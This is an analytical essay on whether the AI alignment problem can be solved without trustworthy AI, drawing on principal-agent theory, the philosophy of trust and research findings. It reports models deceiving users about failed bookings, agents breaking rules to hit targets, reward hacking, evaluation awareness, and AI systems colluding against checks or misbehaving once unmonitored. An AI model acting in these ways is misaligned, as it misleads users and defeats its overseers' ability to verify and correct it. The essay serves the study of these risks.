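# Can the alignment problem be solved without trustworthy AI?

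## The question and the terms it turns on

The alignment problem is how to get capable AI systems to do what the people they act for intend, including where nobody can check the work. Researchers disagree about whether solving it requires AI that deserves trust. Some hold that it does, because instructions and measurements never cover everything people want, and only a trustworthy system will fill in the rest well. Others hold that engineers can get safe and useful work from systems they have no reason to trust, much as a shopkeeper can hire a cashier she barely knows and count the till every night. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from words with more than one meaning, and a small example helps to separate those meanings.

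### A satisfaction score

Suppose a company puts an AI assistant in charge of customer support and tells it to raise the average score on the survey that follows each conversation. Training rewards whatever raises the score. The assistant could raise it by solving more problems. It could also learn to tell angry customers that the survey is long and optional, so that fewer of them answer. Because angry customers give low scores, the average would rise even though customers were no better off.

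Human staff already do this. *Gaming the Score* (Grayson, 2026), a guide from the polling firm Ipsos, describes employees who know that a survey goes out at the end of a call, so they get upset callers to hang up first. Bain's *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback* mentions front-line workers who "bury" unhappy customers by recording the wrong contact details.

Language models can learn something similar. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to mark down honest reports of the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. The experiment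 shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it gives little evidence of how often it happens in real products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a milder problem in a deployed chatbot. Users rarely rewarded clarifying questions, so a model that predicted their thumbs-up ratings scored wordy answers above useful questions. The developers decided against training directly on that signal.

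The company in the example wants its customers' problems solved. This is its true objective, which is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The survey score is a proxy objective, a measurable substitute that developers train or tell a system to pursue. Steering unhappy customers away from the survey is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways the designers did not intend.

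Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, and point out that this gap can cause harm without any deception. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Emergencies are so rare that they barely affect the average error. A model can therefore lower its average error by predicting ordinary lane-keeping slightly better while getting worse at avoiding collisions.

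This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it hard. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Satisfaction scores are prone to this because, as Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) observes, customers can rate only what they notice right away. A driver can judge a mechanic's manners today but the brakes only months later. The philosopher Onora O'Neill described the same problem in public services in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She wrote that schools have reason to choose the exam board with the easier papers, and that even the people who devise performance indicators know that these are "at very best surrogates for the real objectives".

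Not every task has this gap. When the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the proxy and the true objective coincide, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note. The two sides disagree about how much other work can come to resemble proof checking.

### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out with some freedom of action. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) lists everyday pairs: car owner and mechanic, homeowner and estate agent, shareholders and chief executive. In each pair, the agent may want something the principal does not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply this idea to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They attribute the conflict between a system's goal and its designer's to the difference between the proxy objective the system is given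 and the true objective.

Discretion means the choices an agent's instructions leave open. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) stresses that delegation fails without enough of it. A support assistant with no discretion, for example, could only follow a script. The paper also notes that economists take both parties' goals as given and study how the principal can manage the conflict, whereas AI developers have to give the agent its goals. Developers can therefore hope to build a trustworthy agent instead of searching for one, but they still rely largely on measurable proxies to convey those goals.

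LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a correct objective would not be enough to prevent misalignment, which can also come from what the principal cannot know. The company may not see what the assistant tells customers (economists call this moral hazard), or may not know before deployment what the assistant is disposed to do (adverse selection). Some conduct also cannot be verified, where verification means establishing by test, inspection or proof that a system or its output meets a stated standard. LaCroix also asks whose objective counts. If the managers would rather not hear complaints, an assistant that hides them serves its principal but fails the customers.

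### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, whatever its motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* illustrates this with an alarm clock. A person whose alarm fails is disappointed but has not been betrayed. Trust, as distinct from mere reliance, means accepting vulnerability to an agent's discretion in the expectation that it will act well towards you. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust her in this sense, because they cannot foresee everything that will happen and expect her to make many small decisions for the child's good. If they watch the whole evening on a camera, they still rely on her, but beyond some level of monitoring they no longer trust her much.

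Some philosophers, however, treat trust as only a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk, and some authors use the word for any confident reliance, including reliance on an alarm clock. Someone who says "We need AI we can trust" may therefore want a system with something like good will, or only one that works.

An AI system is trustworthy if it has the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. These include competence as well as good motives, since a kind babysitter who falls asleep is not trustworthy. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust something untrustworthy or fail to trust something trustworthy. An honest mechanic who has just moved to town may be trustworthy even though nobody there trusts him yet. O'Neill's *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the opposite example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff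 with their savings. Trusting him more would have made things worse.

Verification can replace trust. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," O'Neill said in the 2002 lectures, though she also thought that every chain of guarantees ends somewhere, since even when auditors check the accounts, someone has to decide whether to trust the auditors. Verification can also help people decide whom to trust, because a good audit can "support and reveal trustworthiness and untrustworthiness", according to Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*.

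### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that alignment "needs trust" could mean any of four things:

1. The system must be trustworthy.
2. People must trust the system.
3. A trustworthy system would be enough.
4. People's trust in the system would be enough.

The support desk example shows the difference. To show that it doesn't need a trustworthy assistant, the company would have to get good service from an untrustworthy one. It could use a separate system to survey a random sample of customers, which is roughly what Grayson advises for human staff. The assistant could then no longer choose who answers, but it could still flatter customers before the survey arrives. Whether such fixes can keep up with a more capable system is an empirical question.

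Whether people must trust the assistant is a separate question. If a manager rereads every message from a trustworthy assistant, the assistant does no harm but saves very little work. Trust starts to look necessary when the benefit comes from no longer checking the assistant's work.

Whether trustworthiness would be enough depends partly on whom the assistant is trustworthy towards, because the managers who dislike complaints may find it perfectly loyal. It also depends on whether anyone can tell a trustworthy system from a good imitation. Hardly anyone would argue that trust alone is enough, since Madoff's investors trusted him while he defrauded them. But people implicitly assume it is when they measure success by public confidence. Confidence is another proxy, which a developer can raise without improving the system, much as the assistant raised its score.

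The literature does not always distinguish these terms. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes an "untrustworthiness problem" that is partly a lack of trustworthiness, because the agent cannot handle choices where its principal's preferences are incomplete, and partly a lack of trust, because people are suspicious of handing it such choices. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more careful. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes someone a duty of loyalty, and the paper holds that building AI to that standard is sufficient for alignment but not necessary.

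### What counts as a solution

"Necessary" always means necessary for something, and here that something is a solution to the alignment problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the more exact accounts of what a solution would be. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is concerned with superintelligent AI, by which he means systems vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. He sets four conditions:

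- **Safety**: humanity avoids a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits**: people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. Access is enough; they need not make good use of it.
- **Creation**: somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
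- **Elicitation**: people become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, getting the performance an agent would give if it tried its best to do the task as they wanted.

To fail on the problem is to fail on Safety. The ways of not failing differ in the other conditions.

| Outcome | Safety | Creation | Elicitation | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | yes | no | no | possible by other routes |
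| Handling | yes | yes | no | possible by other routes |
| Solving | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Carlsmith wrote that humanity was avoiding the problem at the time of his essay, since nobody had built superintelligent agents. Avoiding the problem doesn't require a trustworthy superintelligent agent, because it involves no superintelligent agents. Carlsmith suggests that we might still get the benefits from AI that is not agentic, agents with narrow or uneven abilities, agents that are very fast but only somewhat better than humans, or enhanced human brains. These routes may be slower or more expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a modest example of what a narrow system can do. LaCroix attributes part of its success to a tightly specified target and a small set of stakeholders. Handling the problem means having superintelligent agents but using them only for limited work,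 perhaps mathematics, or under severe restrictions.

Trustworthiness matters most if the alignment problem is solved, because people would then be getting the main benefits from the agents themselves. Even so, Carlsmith deliberately leaves the agents' motives out of his definition of solving it. The definition depends on whether people can elicit the agents' capabilities safely, and limits on what an agent is able to do may provide part of that safety. He treats as "baggage" the idea that an aligned superintelligence must be trustworthy with practically any amount of power. But he wants these agents to help design the next generation of AI, and he accepts that some of them would have to choose to help, given the options they actually face. Those agents would need to be trustworthy in a limited way, but not enough to be trusted with absolute power.

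The answer depends on what counts as a solution. Carlsmith uses "complete alignment" to mean superintelligences that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection, and by that standard a solution without trustworthy AI is close to a contradiction. His own standard is looser. If a dictator's AI general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator wanted it to, Safety may still hold, because no AI has gone rogue. Anyone who counts that invasion as a failure of alignment will think that loyalty to a principal is not enough for a solution. LaCroix goes further and calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake, since alignment comes in degrees and is always relative to particular people.

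### The two positions and the evidence that bears on them

The case for trustworthy AI is reconstructed here from the arguments of different writers. Any objective that people can write down or measure leaves something out, and a capable system that optimises it will find the gap. People who delegate to the system therefore face the same problem as any principal who relies on an agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that economists understand the alignment problem this way. Contracts and audits reduce the problem but cannot eliminate it, because checks are incomplete and somebody has to vouch for the checkers. The agent is therefore left with some discretion. On this view, only an agent that uses its discretion well when nobody is looking can solve the problem, so alignment research has to produce such agents.

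The opposing position is that solving the alignment problem does not require trustworthy AI, because people routinely get good results from things and people they do not trust. Engineers can verify outputs, keep systems in narrow roles, withhold dangerous powers and have systems check one another. If these measures work, a system's motives matter little. Trustworthiness is also not sufficient, because a loyal system can carry out a bad master's wishes, and because trustworthiness that nobody can establish gives people no sound basis for acting. Trust is even less useful as a condition for alignment, because people can trust a system for bad reasons.

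Conceptual argument can settle some of these questions, such as whether "trust" is the right word for an attitude to a machine, but not whether checks hold up under pressure. Economic models of delegation bear on the question of checks because they show when a principal gains from employing an agent with different goals. Mathematical results set limits on what anyone can verify about a system and on how far a proof about one part applies to the whole. Engineering designs are attempts to combine untrusted parts into a safe system. One hazard for these designs is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks they were meant to place on one another.

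Experiments show how existing models behave. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. A panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in 62.8 per cent of Grok-4.20's runs and in none of Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs. So pressure to meet a proxy target does not lead every model to break rules equally often. With only 40 tasks sampled, however, Claude's result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 9 per cent across tasks of this kind. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes any such result harder to interpret, because the model may then behave differently. Incidents in real use are less open to that doubt, but they have no control group,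 and outsiders often depend on the developer's account of what happened.

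## The argument that proxy failures call for trustworthy agents

The case for trustworthy AI begins with the modest observation that measures of success leave things out. It ends with the much stronger claim that people cannot solve the alignment problem without AI systems that deserve trust. The steps in between are:

1. Every objective that people can actually give a system is a proxy for what they want.
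2. The gap between the proxy and the true objective is a conflict between what the system pursues and what its principal wants.
3. No instructions or incentives cover every case the system will meet.
4. A useful system therefore has discretion.
5. Nobody can fully check how the system uses its discretion, so the principal is vulnerable.
6. Accepting that vulnerability is sensible only if the system is trustworthy.

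It follows that people can sensibly delegate to useful AI systems only if those systems are trustworthy. Premises 3 to 6 are enough to establish this conclusion. The first two explain why anyone should expect a system to misuse its discretion.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Travis LaCroix defends the early steps but draws different conclusions from them. In his 2022 draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, he concluded that robust alignment requires language, and in 2026 he concluded that it requires governance. The later steps come from Braun and Albrecht's *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*, a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center. They conclude that trustworthy AI is necessary, but they start from the risk of relying on any agent rather than from proxies.

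### From a gap to a conflict

LaCroix finds proxies at every stage of building a machine-learning system. The task stands in for a real-world problem, the formula that training optimises stands in for the true objective, and the training data stand in for the world. His main example is predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train a model on past arrests to predict where crime will happen. Arrest records reflect where the police have been more than where crime occurs. Police use the model's predictions to send officers to places with many past arrests, the officers make more arrests there, and developers train the next model on those arrests.

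A sound proof checker has no such gap, so "every objective" should be "nearly every objective". This change weakens the argument only slightly, unless a great deal of valuable work turns out to resemble proof checking.

Showing that the gap is a conflict requires further argument. Economists and lawyers have long studied conflicts between principals and agents, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls this work a "clear analogue" of the alignment problem. LaCroix's 2022 draft calls the relation "not an analogy but identity", at least in formal structure. Both problems arise when one party acts on behalf of another and either their objectives differ or one of them lacks information that the other has. This holds whether the agent is a person, a company or a program. LaCroix adds that problems with the same structure may still have different solutions.

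The identity claim supports the second premise less than it seems to, because on the 2022 account a conflict of objectives is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. In the standard economic model, a principal who can see everything the agent knows and does can write a contract that controls the agent completely, however much their aims differ. Conversely, two parties with the same aim can fail because they lack information. LaCroix gives the example of a game in which a principal picks a number and an agent has to guess it. Both win if the guess is right, so their interests don't conflict, but the agent will usually guess wrong. LaCroix concludes that missing information creates the problem and that conflicting values only make it worse. On that view, the natural remedies are communication and inspection, and trustworthiness matters only when those are not enough.

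LaCroix changed this for AI in 2026. He now says that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program. Since nobody can specify those completely, a bad objective can cause misalignment by itself. This change saves the premise but weakens the comparison with human agents. A mechanic who overcharges has interests of his own to set aside, but it is less clear what loyalty would require of a system whose only "interest" is the formula its developers wrote.

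The philosopher Rune Nyrup raises a related doubt in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a review of LaCroix's 2025 book. Nyrup accepts the part about proxies but questions whether the analogy with human agents extends to information. Human agents usually know more than their principals about their own conduct and abilities, whereas an AI system may lack this knowledge or be unable to use it as a person would. The principal is still just as vulnerable, but good motives help less when neither party knows what is wrong, because a well-meaning system cannot warn anyone about a fault it cannot detect.

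### Why instructions run out

A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every possible situation and what it would get for doing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that real contracts almost never do this. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, and because some conduct is impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. People who design reward functions leave gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

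The problem is worse for language models because so many conversations are possible. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output, and nobody can generate all the pairs.

Developers can give a model general principles instead, but principles leave gaps too. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is tired and can't concentrate. Under these principles, the answer should be accurate, refer him to an expert and not frighten him. An accurate answer might mention depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while a soothing one might tell him to relax and get some sleep. The principles don't specify which of them takes priority. In practice, human or AI annotators decide this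 when they pick the better of two answers during training.

Buyl and colleagues measured how annotators used this freedom in two datasets of human preferences about safety. They judged the discretion excessive and found that annotators often used it arbitrarily, preferring answers that the principles counted against. Models trained on such data then develop their own priorities. The off-the-shelf models in the study (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) weighed the principles quite differently from the human annotators. So even a developer who publishes a list of principles may not know which ones a model will prioritize.

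Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a longer list of principles would not help. A principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, and a second principle for interpreting the first would raise the same question.

People still get by with incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the customs and laws that surround a contract, which let a court or the parties supply the missing terms. They propose research on AI that can do the same. Such a system would need to be good at working out what people would have agreed to. It would also have to act on the answer, which raises the question of whether people could trust it to do so.

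Incomplete instructions do not by themselves give a system discretion. The company could tell its support assistant to pass every case outside a script to a human, but the assistant would then save much less work. The fourth premise is therefore about useful systems. *Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, explains that an agent helps its principal by using abilities, knowledge or time that the principal lacks. The agent needs freedom to use them, and that freedom also lets a misaligned agent do harm.

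### From discretion to trust

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that because principals choose agents for their specialised knowledge, "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance" (quoted in LaCroix's 2022 draft). Agency law, which governs relationships such as that of client and lawyer, starts from the same problem. According to *Governing AI Agents*, principals have little control over their agents unless they give up some of the benefit of delegating. For example, a client who wanted to check every judgement her lawyer made would have to learn the law herself, which would leave her with little need for the lawyer.

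Braun and Albrecht argue from this limit that trustworthy AI is necessary. Developers design AI systems to act and make decisions, often without supervision or in unfamiliar surroundings, so relying on these systems carries the same kind of risk as relying on people. Strict control cannot remove that risk entirely without also removing what makes the systems desirable. Braun and Albrecht hold that trust is the "paradigmatic" way to manage a low but real risk when agents cooperate, and that it works only if the other party is trustworthy.

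But people often manage a low but real risk without trusting anyone. A shopkeeper, for example, can keep little cash in the till and insure against theft. Even if trust is the typical way to handle such risks, it need not be the only way. The last premise is more plausible in a weaker form, on which accepting the vulnerability is sensible only if the system is trustworthy or the worst it could do is tolerable. Much of the opposing position consists of ways to keep the worst case tolerable. The argument for trust is then strongest where a system could do harm that nobody could reverse or compensate for, such as the loss of control that Carlsmith's Safety condition rules out.

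The argument also depends on what trustworthiness involves. Braun and Albrecht divide it into reliability, competence at the task, and a motive for doing the task that someone can justify in normative terms. They accept that AI systems have no point of view from which to justify their own actions, and so call them "pseudo-agents". Developers can give the justification on a system's behalf, provided they commit to strict standards of ethics and transparency. Braun and Albrecht insist that people must still trust the system as well as its developers, because the system performs the task. Some philosophers would object that trust makes sense only towards someone who can answer for what they do.

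A less demanding version of the last step leaves motives out. It concerns plans to delegate alignment research to AI systems, including decisions about what counts as misaligned behaviour. Nobody has an independent standard for judging that work, so people cannot verify it before they delegate and, the argument goes, will have to trust the system's discretion. That trust is justified if the system meets three conditions: its architecture lets it handle cases that its rules don't settle, it handles them predictably, and it is corrigible, meaning that people can find and correct its mistakes without resistance.

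None of these conditions requires good will, so a system might meet them and still count only as reliable on Braun and Albrecht's definition. People also have to check whether a system meets them, and evaluation awareness can hide the mistakes that people would need to correct. Trust was supposed to replace verification in this argument, but some verification is still needed to show that the trust is justified.

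### A thermostat and two assistants

Three cases help show what each premise contributes to the argument. In the first, a homeowner who wants a comfortable bedroom sets a thermostat in a warm hallway to 20 degrees. The hallway stays at 20 degrees and the bedroom stays cold. The hallway temperature has failed as a proxy for bedroom comfort, and the homeowner needs to move the sensor. But the thermostat has no discretion, and nobody would call the problem a conflict.

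This counts against the second premise, that the gap between proxy and true objective is a conflict. Defenders can reply that agency comes in degrees. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, and they see no threshold between simple mechanisms and intelligent robots. It would be easier to describe a heating system as working against the homeowner if it could learn many ways to change the sensor's reading and found that warming only the sensor saved energy. The reply is fair, but defenders who make it concede that a failed proxy does not create a need for trust until the system has choices to make.

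Now suppose the support assistant is loyal and wants whatever the company wants, and the company tells it to raise the survey score. The assistant will ask whether the company really means the score only if it notices that a higher score might not serve the company's purpose. If it mistakes the score for the purpose, it will pursue the score out of loyalty. Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps: principals work out their goals, they convey those goals to the agent, and the agent turns the goals into actions. Here the assistant could perform the last step perfectly and still disappoint the company, because the company's managers got one of the first two wrong.

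An assistant that notices the problem still has to decide what to do about it. Razeghi lists some options: ask a question, go ahead with a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. Asking at the right moment takes competence as well as loyalty, because an assistant that asked about everything would be a nuisance, and CharacterFlywheel found that users rarely reward questions.

The case also depends on how the company uses the score. If a manager writes it into the assistant's instructions, a loyal assistant can still pursue the purpose behind it, but if developers train the assistant on it, they may never get a loyal assistant. LaCroix observes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates, so training on the score may make it the assistant's goal. The loyal assistant therefore again gives a reason to doubt the second premise, since the proxy still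 fails even though the company and the assistant have no conflict.

The last case is a disloyal assistant with a perfect measure. The assistant would rather steer customers towards a rival's product, but the company has a tamper-proof measure of exactly what it wants. If the company applies the measure to every reply before it goes out and blocks those that fail, it will never send a bad reply, even though it has no reason to trust the assistant. A proof checker does the same for mathematics. The third premise is false here because the measure, by stipulation, covers every case, and without that premise the need for trust disappears.

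But a perfect measure helps only if somebody can apply it in time. The company might learn only months later whether a customer's problem stayed solved, or might be able to review only one conversation in fifty. The assistant could then do harm before anyone finds out, and a later penalty may not repair the damage. So the need for trust depends more on the fifth premise, that nobody can fully check the system, than on the imperfection of proxies.

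### Can developers simply choose the right goals?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves raise an objection to treating alignment as a principal-agent problem. Developers, unlike employers, give the agent its goals. An AI agent and its designer therefore share, in principle, the same goal, so the agent would not seem to need any incentive to behave well.

They reply that once training begins, the system acts on the reward function it was given, which differs from what the designer wanted. Each side can then do better by its own standard at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic". The term would apply to the support assistant that learned to discourage angry customers from answering the survey, and it does not imply any plotting. A "strongly strategic" system would rewrite its own rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

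Korinek and Balwit reply that the two situations have a "deeper equivalence". Principals use incentives to work around goals they can do little to change. Programmers face a similar constraint when they have to build on old software that makes some results easy and others very hard. People also sometimes change what others want, as when parents try to give their children good goals or military leaders try to inspire their troops.

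Both replies show that conflict can arise because developers have only partial control over a system's goals, but they don't show that it must arise or how often it does. Still, the objection does limited damage to the trust argument, because a developer who gave a competent system the right goals would have built something close to the trustworthy agent that, according to the argument, people need.

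### Is the gap a failure to generalise?

A second objection is that the gap between proxy and true objective is a learning problem, which people can study and measure without invoking conflict or trust. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalize this view, defining a proxy as a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ measures how badly a system does on an example. The distribution D sets which examples count and how often each kind comes up. The threshold τ is the highest average loss people will accept. One proxy for the support desk might be the rate of wrong refund amounts in conversations about refunds, with a threshold of 1 per cent. Another might be how often the assistant discourages complaints from angry customers.

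Since no single proxy captures the true objective, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a large family of them, each standing for one requirement. They measure a system h by the share of requirements it fails:

Pr[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ]

E is the average loss over examples x drawn from D, and Pr is the probability over requirements drawn at random from the family. Once a system meets a requirement, it gains nothing by doing better on it, so accurate refunds cannot make up for misleading angry customers, as they could with a single average score. Alignment becomes a question of generalisation, namely whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets requirements it has never encountered.

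Testing for this can take surprisingly few examples. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the company wants to reject any assistant that misses more than 5 per cent of the requirements by more than 0.1. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of passing such an assistant by mistake. Under the theorem, the company draws 120 requirements at random, tests the assistant on 35 fresh examples of each (4,200 in all), and accepts it only if it passes every requirement. The general formulas, rounded up, are 2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements and ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each, where ε is the tolerated share of failures, δ the chance of a mistaken pass and γ the margin. The proof does not depend on the assistant's motives, so if tests like this were enough, the company would not have to ask whether the assistant was loyal.

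However, the guarantee covers only the chosen family of requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose one that represents people's intentions. If nobody thinks to include a requirement about recording customers' contact details correctly, no test drawn from the family will check for it. The family is a proxy for the true objective, so the argument's first premise applies to it too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share the blind spots of the system under test. People would then have to decide how much to rely on that agent.

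The theorem also assumes that the system stays fixed and that the test examples are drawn independently from the distributions named in the requirements, so it does not protect against evaluation awareness. Razeghi similarly points out that audits using a fixed set of answers can miss failures that appear only in answers the model writes itself. The 5 per cent of requirements that a system may fail could also include the most important one.

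Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the system meets worst, then combines the resulting models. The combined model provably meets all the training requirements if some single model could meet them by a margin and the learning procedure reliably finds a nearly optimal model for each weighting. The method does not guarantee success on unseen requirements, and they say the main question they leave open is when learning generalises to those.

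Answering that question would bring the two sides closer together. A system that reliably met unwritten requirements would be using its discretion well, which is most of what people want from a trustworthy agent. Braun and Albrecht would still ask whether it had the right sort of motive. Knowing the motive would be useful if it helped predict what the system would do in situations unlike any of the tests.

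## The philosophical case for relying on AI without trusting it

Asking about a system's motives assumes that it has some. Several philosophers deny this, or deny that a machine's motives could be of the kind that trust requires. They hold that people can rely on AI as they rely on an alarm clock, but should reserve their trust for the people and institutions behind it. If they are right, trustworthy AI is impossible, and any solution to the alignment problem will have to manage without it. Whether reliance can replace trust is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of AI.

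### Three accounts of trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) sorts theories of trust into three groups. On all three, trusting a friend to keep a secret involves being confident that she will keep it, thinking her capable of keeping it, and being vulnerable if she doesn't. The theories differ on her motive. On the rational account, her motive is irrelevant, and I trust her by predicting from her record that she will stay quiet. On the affective account, I expect her to stay quiet out of goodwill and because she knows I am counting on her. On the normative account, I expect her to stay quiet because she ought to, and I can rightly blame her if she talks. Only the affective and normative accounts explain why I would feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, if she talked.

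Ryan argues that AI satisfies only the rational account. An AI system feels nothing, so it can't care that people depend on it, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. He then argues that the rational account describes reliance, not trust. His example, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict that he will treat them well, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, but Ryan thinks they can only rely on him.

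The employer also illustrates the case for doing without trust. The women have no reason to trust him, but he treats them decently as long as the penalties are real and he expects to be caught.

Ryan was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission. Its 2019 guidelines asked for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. He worries that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from its makers. If a self-driving car crashes because its decision-making is faulty, the manufacturer should not be able to escape responsibility by saying the car was autonomous. He would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask organisations to be trustworthy. This policy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reliable AI is available for every task people want to delegate.

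### Does trusting a machine change what it does?

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. People depend on one another for much of what they want, which makes them vulnerable. Trust reduces this vulnerability because a trustworthy person sees being counted on to do something as an extra reason to do it. By contrast, expecting a car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown. In a blog summary, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al adds that YouTube's algorithm will not recommend better videos to people who trust it.

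Pepijn Al's test for trustworthiness is responsiveness to trust, so he can allow trust in dogs and institutions. But a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust fails this test, even if it delivers perfect care. Most patients would settle for that care, and someone worried about alignment would likewise settle for perfect conduct from an indifferent machine. The lack of responsiveness is therefore not in itself a problem for alignment.

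The comparison with cars is weaker for language models, because a user can tell a chatbot that she will be relying on its answer in court, and the answer may change as a result. It is debatable whether the model has then taken her trust as a reason. This responsiveness could also make things worse, since a model that can recognise when people are testing it might also recognise when they have stopped checking, and behave badly only then. Trusting that model would make people more vulnerable, so they need to know how a system behaves without checks before they relax them.

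### Reliability scores in place of moral character

Ryan and Pepijn Al argue that AI cannot be trustworthy. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree, and add that it doesn't need to be. They start from the common view that trustworthiness is reliability plus something else, which they take to be moral rationality, or doing the right thing for the right reasons. An agent is morally rational only if it understands a moral norm as a norm or feels moved to follow it. Reliability is consistent competence, meaning that the agent succeeds at its task and would also succeed in relevant situations that have not yet come up.

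Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child-welfare staff use when someone phones to report mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a risk score. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and otherwise a human screener decides. She may know things the tool does not, such as that two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. A wrong score can mislead her and harm a child or family.

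Dorsch and Deroy attribute the danger to the screener's uncertainty about when to follow the score. If she followed it exactly when it was right, the danger would disappear. Giving the tool a conscience would not help her do this, because wanting to protect children doesn't reveal which facts predict abuse. Even a morally perfect human in the tool's place could give bad advice. Learning that a score of 15 out of 20 came from fear rather than sadness wouldn't help her either. An explanation of the score would help, but a tool can provide one without any moral sense.

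Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool report a second number, its confidence in the risk score. It might give a score of 18 out of 20 with 80 per cent confidence, or the same score with only 20 per cent. The tool could add that its confidence depends on a parent's recent drug charges and would fall sharply without them. The screener could then rely on the tool more when it is more likely to be right. They cite experiments in which confidence scores of this kind helped people do so.

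Dorsch and Deroy still give trust a role between people. Suppose you ask your partner, who has never cut hair, to cut yours. Your partner has no record as a barber, but you know they care how you would feel about a careless job. Trust fills the gap left by the missing record. It often works because moral goodness, in Dorsch and Deroy's words, "occasionally functions as a proxy for goodness in specific tasks". They think no such gap need arise when developers train a system on data with a ground truth, meaning that the right answers are known. They limit their argument to such systems.

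Even there, the ground truth may be the wrong one. The screening tool predicts how likely child-welfare services are to become involved with a family in the long term, not whether a child is being harmed. Repeated allegations, including those made in revenge, also raise the tool's score. As with LaCroix's predictive policing, a reliability score based on these predictions would measure how well the tool predicts a proxy, in this case official involvement.

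### A system that is right 95 per cent of the time

Reliability scores are also limited because the cases a system handles in use never exactly match the ones its developers tested it on. The test data may be old, include too few people from some groups, or leave out inputs designed to fool the system. Somebody also has to choose which score to report, and a poor choice can hide the failures that matter most.

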